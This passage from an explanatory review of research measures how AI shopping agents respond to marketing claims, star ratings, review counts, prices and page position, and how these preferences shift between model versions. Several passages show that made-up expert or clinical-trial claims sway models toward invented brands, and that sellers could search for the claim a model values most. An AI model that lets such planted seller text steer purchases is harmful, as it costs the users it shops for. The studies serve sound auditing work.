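The human participants saw only the original pairs, so their 9.9 points can be compared only with the first column. Eight of the seventeen models responded more strongly to the inserted sentences than people did, and nine responded less strongly. The most responsive model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved nearly four times as far as people did. Cherep and colleagues describe agents as far more susceptible than humans, which is true of their average across order, ratings, prices and sentences, but not of inserted sentences alone.

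The people's response also came largely from the Wirecutter sentence. The size of that response is in line with earlier research. Cherep and colleagues cite reviews that find an average effect on people of about 6% to 9% from nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. We don't know how people would respond if ratings and prices were equal. They might also rely on a bestseller claim if they had no other basis for choosing.

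A smaller experiment found mostly weaker effects. Six models each made 800 choices among 20 sets of three products, and the sentences shifted selection by 25.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 24.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.5 for GPT-5 and 4.9 for o3. Ratings mostly determined these choices, as they would on many real pages.

Of the three models tested in both ACES and ABxLab, Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to respond most to the shop's badge and least to the sentences, though the comparison is rough. On ABxLab's scale, the Overall Pick badge would add about 49 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 38 for GPT-4.1 and 74 for Gemini. With ratings and prices equal, the average sentence added 56, 57 and 35 points, respectively.

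The two experiments differ too much to prove that Gemini distinguishes a shop from a seller. One used screenshots and the other used text, and some of the ten sentences are weak. Still, a model's response to badges seems to be a poor predictor of its response to seller claims.

### Putting a price on a claim

Once an agent picks the product with the claim in every trial, a stronger claim can't raise the choice rate any further. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) addresses this with a method called price-equivalent auditing, which raises the product's price until the agent stops favouring it. The audit searches for this price directly, whereas ACES infers a similar quantity from fitted weights.

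The procedure for one claim and one model runs as follows.

1. The researchers write two product cards with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The descriptions are neutral and about equally long.
2. They add one sentence, the claim, to the description of one product.
3. They ask the model which product it would recommend to a customer, and accept only "Left" or "Right" as an answer.
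4. They repeat the question with the price of the product with the claim raised by 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%. The other price stays fixed.
5. At each price they run 24 trials per pair of products. The claim appears equally often on either product and on either side, so a preference for one product or for the left-hand card cancels out.
6. They pool the pairs and find the premium at which the model picks the product with the claim half the time.

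The last step needs no model of the agent's choices. If the share were 60% at a 12% premium and 40% at an 18% premium, a straight line between the two points would cross one half at 15%. Formally, if S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the claim at premium g, the price-equivalent is

$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

which is the smallest premium that brings the share down to one half. If the product with the claim already loses at equal prices, the result is zero or less. If it still wins at the highest price tested, the audit yields only a lower bound.

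Each claim was tested in 1,152 trials (six product pairs × eight prices × 24 repetitions). The full audit had 113,472 trials and tested seven models on six pairs of headphone products. GPT-4o, the reference model, was also tested on six pairs of coffee machines and was the only model tested on every claim.

### What the claims are worth to GPT-4o

At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the headphones with the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It also recommended headphones with a sentence about a printed serial number 99% of the time. Both rates are so close to the maximum that a test at equal prices would make the two sentences seem equally persuasive. However, a price premium of 2.0% cancels the effect of the serial number sentence, while the effect of the bestseller claim lasts up to a premium of 12.9%.

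| Sentence added | Share at equal price, headphones | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "#1 best-selling model", over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in the product's field | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
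| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Printed serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers offsets about $17 and the one about 100,000 customers about $28. The two milder claims offset less than $2 each. The offset jumps between 1,000 and 10,000 customers, but the word "best-selling" first appears at the same step, so the audit doesn't show whether the number or the word causes the jump.

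The claim about 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6% when the rival product carried a neutral sentence of similar length, so an extra sentence alone doesn't explain the premium. When both products carried neutral sentences, the difference was only 0.9%.

Expert recommendations are worth about as much as the strongest bestseller claim if the expertise is relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones. The same sentence on a coffee machine was worth 1.9%, hardly more than the serial number, while "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o evidently connects the expert's field with the product. It could not check whether any such experts existed, so the comparison tests only the claim's relevance.

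In a later experiment, the researchers tried nine sentences on each of five pairs of headphones: three about popularity, three about experts and three about scarcity. An expert sentence had the highest price-equivalent on every pair. In new trials, the best sentence for each pair was worth an average of 13.3 points more than the mean of all nine. A seller with access to the model could run the same search.

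Choice rates can be a misleading measure of how strongly a product claim sways an agent. GPT-4o picks the product with few units left in 95% of ties, but a 1.6% premium is enough to cancel that preference. When one product's text said that nine out of ten buyers keep it and the other's said that one in ten returns it, GPT-4o chose the first only 72% of the time at equal prices, but that preference held up to a premium of 22.3%, even though the two sentences state the same fact. Changing only the format of a number, such as "25%" to "1 in 4" or a rating out of 5 to one out of 10, had no effect when measured by price.

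The exact percentages are less reliable than their order of magnitude. Across the six headphone pairs, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth from 10.0% to more than 26%. The pooled figure ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four wordings of the question to the model, although the four popularity claims ranked in the same order each time. Position also mattered, as the expert sentence was worth 25.7% on the first card and 13.1% on the second.

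Both product categories are durable electrical goods. The main results come from one sentence for each type of claim, so a different scarcity sentence might work better. GPT-4o is also an old model, although the team collected its answers in July 2026.

### Why price sensitivity matters in comparing models

The next table gives the price-equivalents on headphones for six of the seven models, plus Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It leaves out Llama-3.1-8B because that model picked the first option about 97% of the time. The second column gives the share of trials in which each model picked the product that cost 10% more in a control where the two products were otherwise identical and neither carried a claim.

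| Model | Picks the dearer of two identical products | Over 10,000 customers | Over 100,000 customers | Audio experts | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
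| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For all of these models, the two mild popularity claims are worth at most 4%, at least one of the strong ones is worth clearly more, and scarcity is worth at most 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 even avoids the product that is running out, picking it in only 19% of ties. The scarcity results agree with ACES, where the scarcity notice never helped.

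The effect of expert recommendations varies much more, with a price-equivalent of 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.8% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favors the product with the expert sentence, picking it 75% of the time at equal prices. Its price-equivalent is small because it reacts sharply to price. Between two identical products whose prices differ by 2%, it picks the more expensive one only 8% of the time.

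A simple formula makes the point. Suppose that the share S depends on a claim's pull δ minus the premium g times the model's price sensitivity λ, and that a total of zero gives a share of one half. The share then reaches one half where

$$g^* = \frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

so the price-equivalent is large if the claim pulls hard or if the model pays little attention to price. Claude Haiku 4.5 picks the product with the expert sentence in 78% of ties, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its price-equivalent is 4.0%, two and a half times as large. Haiku is simply less sensitive to price, and still picks the dearer of two identical products 18% of the time at a 10% difference.

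In the most extreme case, Nova Micro kept choosing the headphones with a strong bestseller claim even when they cost more than twice as much. But it also picked the more expensive of two identical products nearly half the time, so the audit can't measure how much the claim affects this model's choices.

Price sensitivity is only part of the explanation. When neither product carries a claim, GPT-4o is as sensitive to price as Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it accepts a premium of almost 20% for an expert's recommendation. The claim itself seems to weaken its response to price. Each extra percentage point of price cuts GPT-4o's odds of choosing the more expensive product by about two thirds when there are no claims, but by only about a quarter with the claim about 10,000 customers. Some of that change may come from averaging over product pairs in which the probability of choosing the more expensive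 one reaches one half at different prices. But if a claim does make an agent less sensitive to price, the ACES formula wouldn't capture that effect, because it uses the same price weight for products with and without a badge.

Averaging over pairs can also hide differences between them. For the claim about 10,000 customers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pooled figure is 1.8%, while the median of its six pairs is 10.0%. On some pairs the model stops choosing the product almost at once, which pulls the pooled curve below one half early. Six pairs are too few to say which figure better describes headphones in general.

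Price sensitivity probably also accounts for much of the gap between this audit and ACES, where a badge offset price rises of 65% to 138%. Products on an ACES page differ in brand, rating and other attributes, and a 10% price rise there cuts the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product by only about 14%. When Allouah and colleagues showed the same model eight products that were identical except that one was 10% cheaper, it chose the cheaper one every time. Price matters much more when products are otherwise identical, so the same claim can offset a small price difference in one experiment and a large one in the other.

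Real shops mostly sell products that differ, so a seller might be able to charge a larger premium than the audit suggests. But the ABxLab results imply that a claim has less effect when ratings differ. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger.

### Invented evidence against a known brand

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) used another method to put a money value on claims. They asked three models to choose between a well-known skincare product, such as one from CeraVe, and one from an invented brand with identical specifications. Without any claim, the models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time. Chu and Hou then added marketing text to the invented brand and measured how often the models chose it.

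In the expert text, Chu and Hou made up claims that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had shown it to work. The invented brand now won 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69% with GPT-4o mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. With a popularity claim, which mentioned thousands of positive reviews and a 92% improvement rate, it won 7%, 69% and 81% of the time, respectively. Scarcity again did little, with the brand winning 32% of the time with GPT-4o mini and almost never with the other two.

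Chu and Hou converted these rates using an earlier experiment in which the invented brand had a real advantage and no marketing text. They looked up the advantage that produced the same overall win rate.

| Claim | Win rate, three models together | Equivalent price cut | Equivalent rise in rating | Equivalent number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and clinical trial | 73.3% | 15.3% | 0.17 stars | 1.92 times as many |
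| Popularity | 50.7% | 7.4% | 0.08 stars | 1.62 times as many |
| Scarcity | 11.6% | 1.3% | 0.01 stars | 1.10 times as many |

Chu and Hou's 15.3% is close to the audit's 19.8% for GPT-4o, but the two numbers measure different things. The 15.3% is the discount that helps a product against a famous brand as much as the claim does. The 19.8% is the price premium that cancels the claim's advantage when both brands are unknown. The audit also tests price and claim against each other in the same trial.

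Chu and Hou's conversion also has the ceiling problem. In their price experiment, the win rate levelled off at around 80% however large the discount. The 95% interval for the expert claim's win rate runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. A discount of about 9% matches the lower end, but no discount they tested matches the upper end. The data therefore support an equivalent discount of "at least about 9%" better than one of 15.3%.

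The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more worrying than the pooled result. A better star rating never brought the invented brand's win rate above 42.5%, however large the advantage, while the made-up trial brought it to 55%.

Stronger wording helped with some models but hurt with Claude, so a seller who tunes a claim to one model can lose sales with another. When the text claimed a Stanford partnership, a journal publication and an award, the win rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini and 100% with Gemini 3 Flash but fell to 8.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining the moderate expert claim with the popularity claim lowered the win rate with Claude from 55.0% to 21.2% but raised it to 91.2% with GPT-4o mini. Chu and Hou suggest that Claude treats the combination as too good to be true. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, by contrast, milder claims about popularity, experts and scarcity had roughly additive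 effects on GPT-4o.

### When every seller makes the claim

Most of these experiments give the claim to only one product. A marketplace can maintain that difference by limiting how many badges it awards, but every seller could write "best-selling" or cite a trial.

Chu and Hou listed one well-known brand beside nine invented ones and added the expert text to more and more of the invented brands. The known brand won every time when no rival had the text, but its share fell to 19.8% when one did. Its share rose back to 55.0% when three rivals had the text, 75.4% with six and 93.8% with all nine.

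When every invented brand made the claim, it no longer distinguished any of them, and the models went back to choosing the familiar brand. A seller still couldn't safely leave the claim out, because in 1,414 trials where only some invented brands made it, the models never chose an invented brand without it.

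## Star ratings and review counts

The average star rating shows how satisfied reviewers were, and the number of reviews shows how far a shopper can trust that average and roughly how popular the product is. If individual ratings of a lamp have a standard deviation of one star, the standard error of the average is about 0.29 stars with 12 reviews and about 0.02 with 3,000. A lamp with 4.8 stars from 12 reviews could easily drop to 4.4 as more reviews come in, because its first few buyers happened to rate it higher than most would.

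Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which pulls an average toward the typical rating in its category. The fewer the reviews, the stronger the pull. If the typical rating is m and counts as much as k reviews, a product with n reviews and an average of r gets the adjusted rating

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k\,m + n\,r}{k + n}$$

If the typical rating is 4.3 and counts as 50 reviews (k = 50), the lamp with 4.8 stars from 12 reviews drops to (50 × 4.3 + 12 × 4.8) / 62, or about 4.40. A rival with 4.6 stars from 3,000 reviews stays at about 4.60, so it is the better choice. The result depends on k, which a shop would have to estimate from its own data. If k were below about eight, the first lamp would score higher.

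### What a tenth of a star is worth

In ACES, both the rating and the number of reviews affect all three models' choices. The table's shares for doubled reviews come from the published weights, and Allouah and colleagues report the other results.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Weight of the logarithm of the review count | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
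| A 10% product, with 0.1 stars more | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| A 10% product, with twice the reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price rise that 0.1 stars offsets | 35.4% | 67.3% | 27.9% |
| Price rise that doubling the reviews offsets | 19.4% | 37.4% | 17.2% |

Of the three models, GPT-4.1 responds most to star ratings and review counts. If a $20 lamp's rating rose from 4.5 to 4.6 stars, the seller could raise the price to about $33 and GPT-4.1 would still choose it as often as before. The equivalent price is about $27 for Claude Sonnet 4 and $26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For all three models, though, an extra tenth of a star affects choices about as much as tripling the number of reviews.

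In the headless version, the same 0.1-star increase raises a product's selection rate from 10% to 22.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, 25.7% with GPT-4.1 and 16.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The formula behind these figures gives every tenth of a star the same weight. An agent may respond less to the step from 4.1 to 4.2 than to the step from 4.4 to 4.5, which many shops would display as an extra half star.

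### Whether agents distrust a thin average

The ACES results can't show whether agents do anything like shrinkage, because the formula adds the rating and the review count separately. An extra tenth of a star has the same effect on the score with 12 reviews as with 12,000, and extra reviews raise the score by the same amount whether the average rating is good or bad.

With shrinkage, more reviews make a poor product look worse, whereas in the ACES formula they always make it look better. In the example above, a lamp with 3.8 stars from 12 reviews has an adjusted rating of 4.20, because a low average from so few reviews may just be bad luck. With 3,000 reviews, the adjusted rating falls to 3.81.

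The two approaches can also rank good products differently. For each of the three models, a tenfold increase in reviews raises the ACES score about as much as an extra 0.2 stars, so the formula ranks a product with 4.5 stars from 30,000 reviews above one with 4.6 stars from 3,000. Shrinkage ranks the second product higher because 3,000 reviews are already enough for a reliable average. A shopper might still choose the first because popularity can have its own benefits, such as making spare parts easier to find.

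To test whether agents discount average ratings based on few reviews, an analyst could add a regression term that multiplies the rating by the logarithm of the review count. A positive coefficient would mean that agents respond more to a rating when it is based on more reviews. Allouah and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could run this regression. It might not settle the question, because ACES keeps review counts fairly close to their original values. For example, a listing that starts with 5,000 reviews almost never shows fewer than 250.

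Some developers build the additive approach into their software. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that picks the "best value" product with a fixed formula, which adds points for the star rating and a bonus of one point per 200 reviews, up to a cap. The cap stops a very popular product from winning on its review count alone. But a badly rated product earns the same bonus as a well-rated one with the same number of reviews, and the formula doesn't adjust a 5-star average toward the middle when it comes from only two reviews.

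### One better product among eight

One ACES test checks whether agents notice a better rating by showing them eight listings that are identical except that one is rated 0.1 stars higher. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to look at ratings, but the agent has no reason to prefer any of the other seven, so Allouah and colleagues count choosing one of those as a failure. They ran a matching test with one cheaper listing, and another in which all eight ratings were drawn at random between 4.4 and 4.7.

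| Failure rate | One listing 0.1 stars higher | Random ratings, 4.4 to 4.7 | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 57.3% | 16.3% | 63.7% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 16.0% | 25.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.1% | 11.7% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
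| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The figures come from the paper's appendix (its introduction gives 16% for GPT-4.1). An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time when one listing is better, so GPT-4o did only somewhat better than chance on ratings. Agents failed less often when the ratings differed more. When ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.5, GPT-4o failed 7.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 4.7%.

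Claude Sonnet 4 misses the better-rated product in more than a quarter of trials, even though an extra 0.1 stars raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 15.4% elsewhere in ACES. This is partly because position also affects its choice. For this model, 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to a product's score, while a place in the top row adds 1.22. If the better-rated listing is in the bottom row, the formula gives an otherwise identical listing directly above it, rated 0.1 stars lower, about twice the odds of selection. The bottom-row listing would need a 0.25-star advantage to have equal odds. The equivalent advantage is 0.13 stars for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matches the order of the models' failure rates.

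That explanation is incomplete, because the same weights, taken literally, predict that all three models would fail about 80% of the time, and they failed far less often. The weights come from pages where brands, prices and tags also differ, and a rating evidently counts for much more when nothing else separates the products. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for some columns over others also outweighs a tenth of a star, yet the model never failed.

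The models' explanations for their failures, on price as well as ratings, suggest other causes. Some described all eight listings as identical, apparently missing the difference. Others identified the best listing but picked another without giving a reason. A third group gave reasons, such as preferring the "standard" rating or price, or suspecting that the one that differed was a display error. None of these reasons seems likely to help the buyer, except perhaps suspecting an error when a price looks too low.

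Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a 1% discount, so poor visual perception alone doesn't explain its trouble with ratings. It may check prices more carefully than ratings. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed on ratings less than a quarter as often, so newer models don't always do better.

### Ratings and prices in ABxLab

ABxLab's shop displays ratings as percentages, so a difference of ten points equals half a star. The change of scale itself probably matters little. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested this with GPT-4o by adding "Rated 4.8 out of 5 by buyers" to one product and "Rated 9.6 out of 10 by buyers" to the other. The "4.8 out of 5" wording was worth a price premium of 0.0% on headphones and 0.2% on coffee machines, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals were 0.2% and 0.5%.

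The next table shows how much more likely each agent is to choose the higher-rated or the cheaper of two products, in percentage points. The last column comes from pairs with equal ratings.

| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 16.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
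| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6 | 16.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 21.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 36.6 | 28.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
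| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested |

Fourteen of the seventeen models favour the higher-rated product by more than 30 points. Two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, barely respond to ratings and mostly choose by the order in which the products appear. In a smaller test with three products, ratings had an even larger effect, from 74 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98 for o3.

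The human participants favoured the higher-rated product by 5 points and the cheaper one by 9.4, and neither effect is statistically significant. A study of only 30 people could miss a moderate effect, but would be unlikely to miss one of 60 or 80 points. Cherep and colleagues also cite a field experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. People's tastes differ, so some of their preferences cancel out in an average. Repeated runs of one model show much the same preferences, which may make agents look more extreme than any single shopper would.

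A large response to ratings is more of a concern when the ratings are unreliable, and some are based on very few reviews. In the published example, a headset has a rating of 70% from two reviews. With the shrinkage used above, those two reviews would lower the estimate only from 4.30 stars to 4.27. ABxLab's analysis doesn't include the number of reviews, so it can't show whether the agents gave such ratings less weight.

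Not every model puts ratings first. When agents chose among Amazon sellers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price than the other models did, while Mistral-Nemo gave more weight to the seller's rating and share of positive feedback.

### Ordered rules or trade-offs

Price matters more in ABxLab when ratings are equal. o3's preference for the cheaper product rises from 15 points to 83, and Llama 4 Maverick's rises from 30 to 93. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents follow an ordered rule in which they choose the higher-rated product, use price if the ratings are tied, and use the marketing sentence if the prices are tied too. On the project's website, they call such rules "brittle simple heuristics".

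The size of a difference also seemed to matter less than its direction. In a follow-up with six models, a clearly lower price made a product more attractive, but cutting the price further added little.

This evidence fits an ordered rule, but it also fits an agent that weighs everything together and chooses very consistently. Suppose an agent adds up points for rating and price and always picks the higher total. When ratings differ, they will often outweigh the price. When ratings are equal, the total depends mainly on price, so even a small saving can win nearly every time, and a larger saving can barely increase how often the cheaper product wins. The follow-up doesn't separate the two explanations, because it held ratings roughly constant while varying prices. A better test would give one product a small, fixed rating advantage and raise its price until the agent stopped choosing it, which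 would never happen under a strict ordered rule.

Larger price gaps could also account for some of the stronger response to price in the equal-rating set. The products in each original pair were next to each other when sorted by price, whereas those in an equal-rating pair could be up to ten places apart, so their prices may have differed more.

The proposed order also doesn't fit every model. When ratings were equal, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the cheaper product fell to 20 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the inserted sentences affected its choices more. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no clear preference for the cheaper product in either set.

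Chu and Hou found a similar jump in their experiment with known and invented skincare brands. The smallest advantage they tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients raised the invented brand's win rate from 6% or less to between 64% and 80%, and larger advantages added little. They estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with 0.075 more stars, 1.6 times the reviews or a 7.3% discount.

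Those thresholds come from drawing a straight line between the results for no advantage and the smallest advantage tested, so the real thresholds could be lower. They are also averages across models that responded very differently. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

### The price of a better review score

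Hotel bookings provide better evidence of trade-offs. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Half the choices were between two hotels and half were among three. Each hotel had a price, a review score out of ten and eight other attributes, and the price changed each time the hotel appeared. Five models nearly always chose the first hotel listed, so Kireyev estimated preferences only for the other 23.

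Price didn't affect how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were to book a hotel until it reached about $200 a night, after which they became less likely to book. Other models, including GPT-5.4, became steadily less likely to choose a hotel as its price rose. A strict rule that compares ratings first and considers price only when ratings tie can't easily explain that steady decline, because two hotels would seldom have exactly the same score.

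From the fitted weights, Kireyev calculated what one extra point of review score is worth to each model at a nightly rate of $250:

$$\text{value of one point} = \frac{\beta_{\text{score}}}{|\beta_{\ln \text{price}}|} \times \$250$$

One point out of ten is equivalent to half a star. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of one point ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. A typical model would pay about as much extra for one more point as the room costs. Applying the same formula to the ACES weights gives about $310 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $380 for Claude Sonnet 4 and $640 for GPT-4.1. These values fall within the same range, although the products are different and the formula is only approximate for a change this large.

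A model can respond strongly to scores and still favor low prices, because the dollar value of a point depends on the ratio of the model's weight on score to its weight on price. GPT-5.4 responds more strongly to price than any other model in the study, and a point is worth only $107 to it, compared with $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

All of these values exceed the estimates for people. Kireyev converted the results of earlier hotel studies to the same scale and got between zero and about $61 per point. Those studies measured different things, such as how scores affect the prices hotels charge, and nobody has given the same 3,600 choices to people. The dollar amounts also change with the wording of the prompt, although the models' ranking stays roughly the same.

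These preferences change what a traveller pays. Given the same 1,800 pairs of hotels, with each pair shown in both orders, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini booked rooms at an average of $393.

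## How cue preferences differ between models and change with updates

Two buying agents may choose differently because they run on models from different developers, or on different versions of the same developer's model. A single version can also make different choices when it is shown the same page twice. Repeating a trial many times averages out this randomness but not a real difference between two models.

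One way to compare models is by product share, the probability that a model selects a given product when ACES shuffles only the listings' positions. Each product then appears in every slot about equally often, so a model's position bias doesn't favour any of them.

### Product shares and concentration

Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it only about 25% of the time. A model with no preferences would choose each watch 12.5% of the time. With 1,000 trials per category, chance would shift a 45% share by only about three points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

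Judging by the regression's row counts, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked only about four of the eight products in an average category and never picked the rest. The number rose to 6.4 when ACES also varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Some of the products that Gemini did not pick at first could therefore have sold with a lower price, a better rating or a badge.

Human shoppers want different things, so a lamp that suits only one buyer in twenty still sells. In ACES, every trial in a category starts from the same vague request. Real users would often state a budget or preference, which would spread purchases over more products. These shares therefore probably overstate how concentrated a market run by agents would be.

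### Repeated runs of one version

In late September, the ACES team repeated its August 2025 experiment with the same prompt and the same three models. The table lists each weight for August, then September.

| Weight | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 → 1.250 | 1.045 → 1.076 | 0.344 → 0.659 |
| Sponsored tag | −0.135 → −0.330 | −0.248 → −0.348 | −0.263 → −0.223 |
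| Overall Pick badge | 1.060 → 1.009 | 0.802 → 0.786 | 1.897 → 2.183 |
| Scarcity notice | −0.076 → −0.116 | −0.105 → 0.007 | −0.342 → −0.224 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 → −1.740 | −1.612 → −1.586 | −2.190 → −1.957 |
| One star of rating | 4.913 → 4.886 | 8.300 → 7.862 | 5.388 → 5.739 |
| Review count (logarithm) | 0.415 → 0.431 | 0.739 → 0.756 | 0.501 → 0.491 |

To judge whether a weight really changed, one divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

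$$z = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{\sqrt{se_1^2 + se_2^2}}$$

A z beyond 2, in either direction, occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The change in Gemini's top-row weight has a z of 5.4, so it is almost certainly real. The change in its badge weight has a z of 2.8. Chance would produce at least one z that large among the table's 21 comparisons about one time in ten, so the badge probably became more attractive to Gemini, although the ACES team reports only the top-row change. The badge would raise a 10% chance of selection to 49.6% with the September weight, compared with 42.6% with the August weight.

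The cue preferences of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Claude's weight for the sponsored tag appears to have more than doubled, but the September figure may be a misprint. The published table marks it as only just significant, even though it is nearly five times its standard error, which would normally get the strongest significance mark.

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same name throughout, but Google may have changed the model, or how its servers run it, between August and September. The experiment doesn't show which, if either, happened.

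### The Gemini 2.5 Flash update

The ACES team began with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. While the team was writing the paper, Google replaced the preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then showed the new version the same listings, again shuffling only their positions.

Market shares changed a great deal between the preview and the official version. A Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6 points of share, the Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 and an MROCO mouse pad lost 16.5. A SUNMORY lamp replaced a TORCHSTAR one as the most popular office lamp, and Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle as the leading toilet paper. With about 1,000 trials per category for the preview and 500 for the official version, chance could account for less than six points of any one of these changes.

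The shares don't show why the new version chose the Fitbit Versa less often. The watch's price and rating were the same in every trial, so the new version may have given less weight to the brand or more weight to the price. An experiment would have to randomise prices and ratings for both versions to separate these explanations.

Position preferences also changed. The next table, calculated from the published weights, shows how often each version would pick each slot if all eight listings were identical.

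| Version and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, top | 9.5% | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Preview, bottom | 10.2% | 9.0% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Official, top | 15.8% | 9.0% | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| Official, bottom | 8.8% | 5.0% | 11.8% | 10.1% |

The preview made 52% of its choices from the bottom row, and the official version made 64% from the top. The preview's lean toward the bottom was so slight that it may have had no real preference, but the shift toward the top is far too large to be chance. A seller who had paid for the top-left corner would have wasted money under the preview but had a good slot after the update.

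Some of that shift may be drift within the official version rather than a result of the update. In the full experiments, that version made 59% of its choices from the top row in August and 66% in September, though even 59% is well above the preview's 48%. The left-right preference hardly changed, with both versions making a little over 60% of their choices from the right half of the page.

### From the August to the December 2025 models

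By December 2025, the ACES team had tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Opus and Pro are more expensive product lines than the August Sonnet and Flash models, so any difference combines the effects of a newer generation and a more powerful class of model.

The main effects ran in the same directions as in the August results. On the project's poster, Allouah and colleagues report that a sponsored tag makes an agent less likely to choose a product and that a platform endorsement makes it significantly more likely. They also report that the models prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more reviewed. The poster's list of effects leaves out the scarcity notice, which had no clear effect on two of the August models. Six models from three developers is a fairly small sample, and the developers train on much of the same web text, so the models' agreement is weaker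 evidence than six independent results would be.

Position is the exception, because the newer models still favor different slots. The December revision describes strong position biases that vary between versions as well as between developers.

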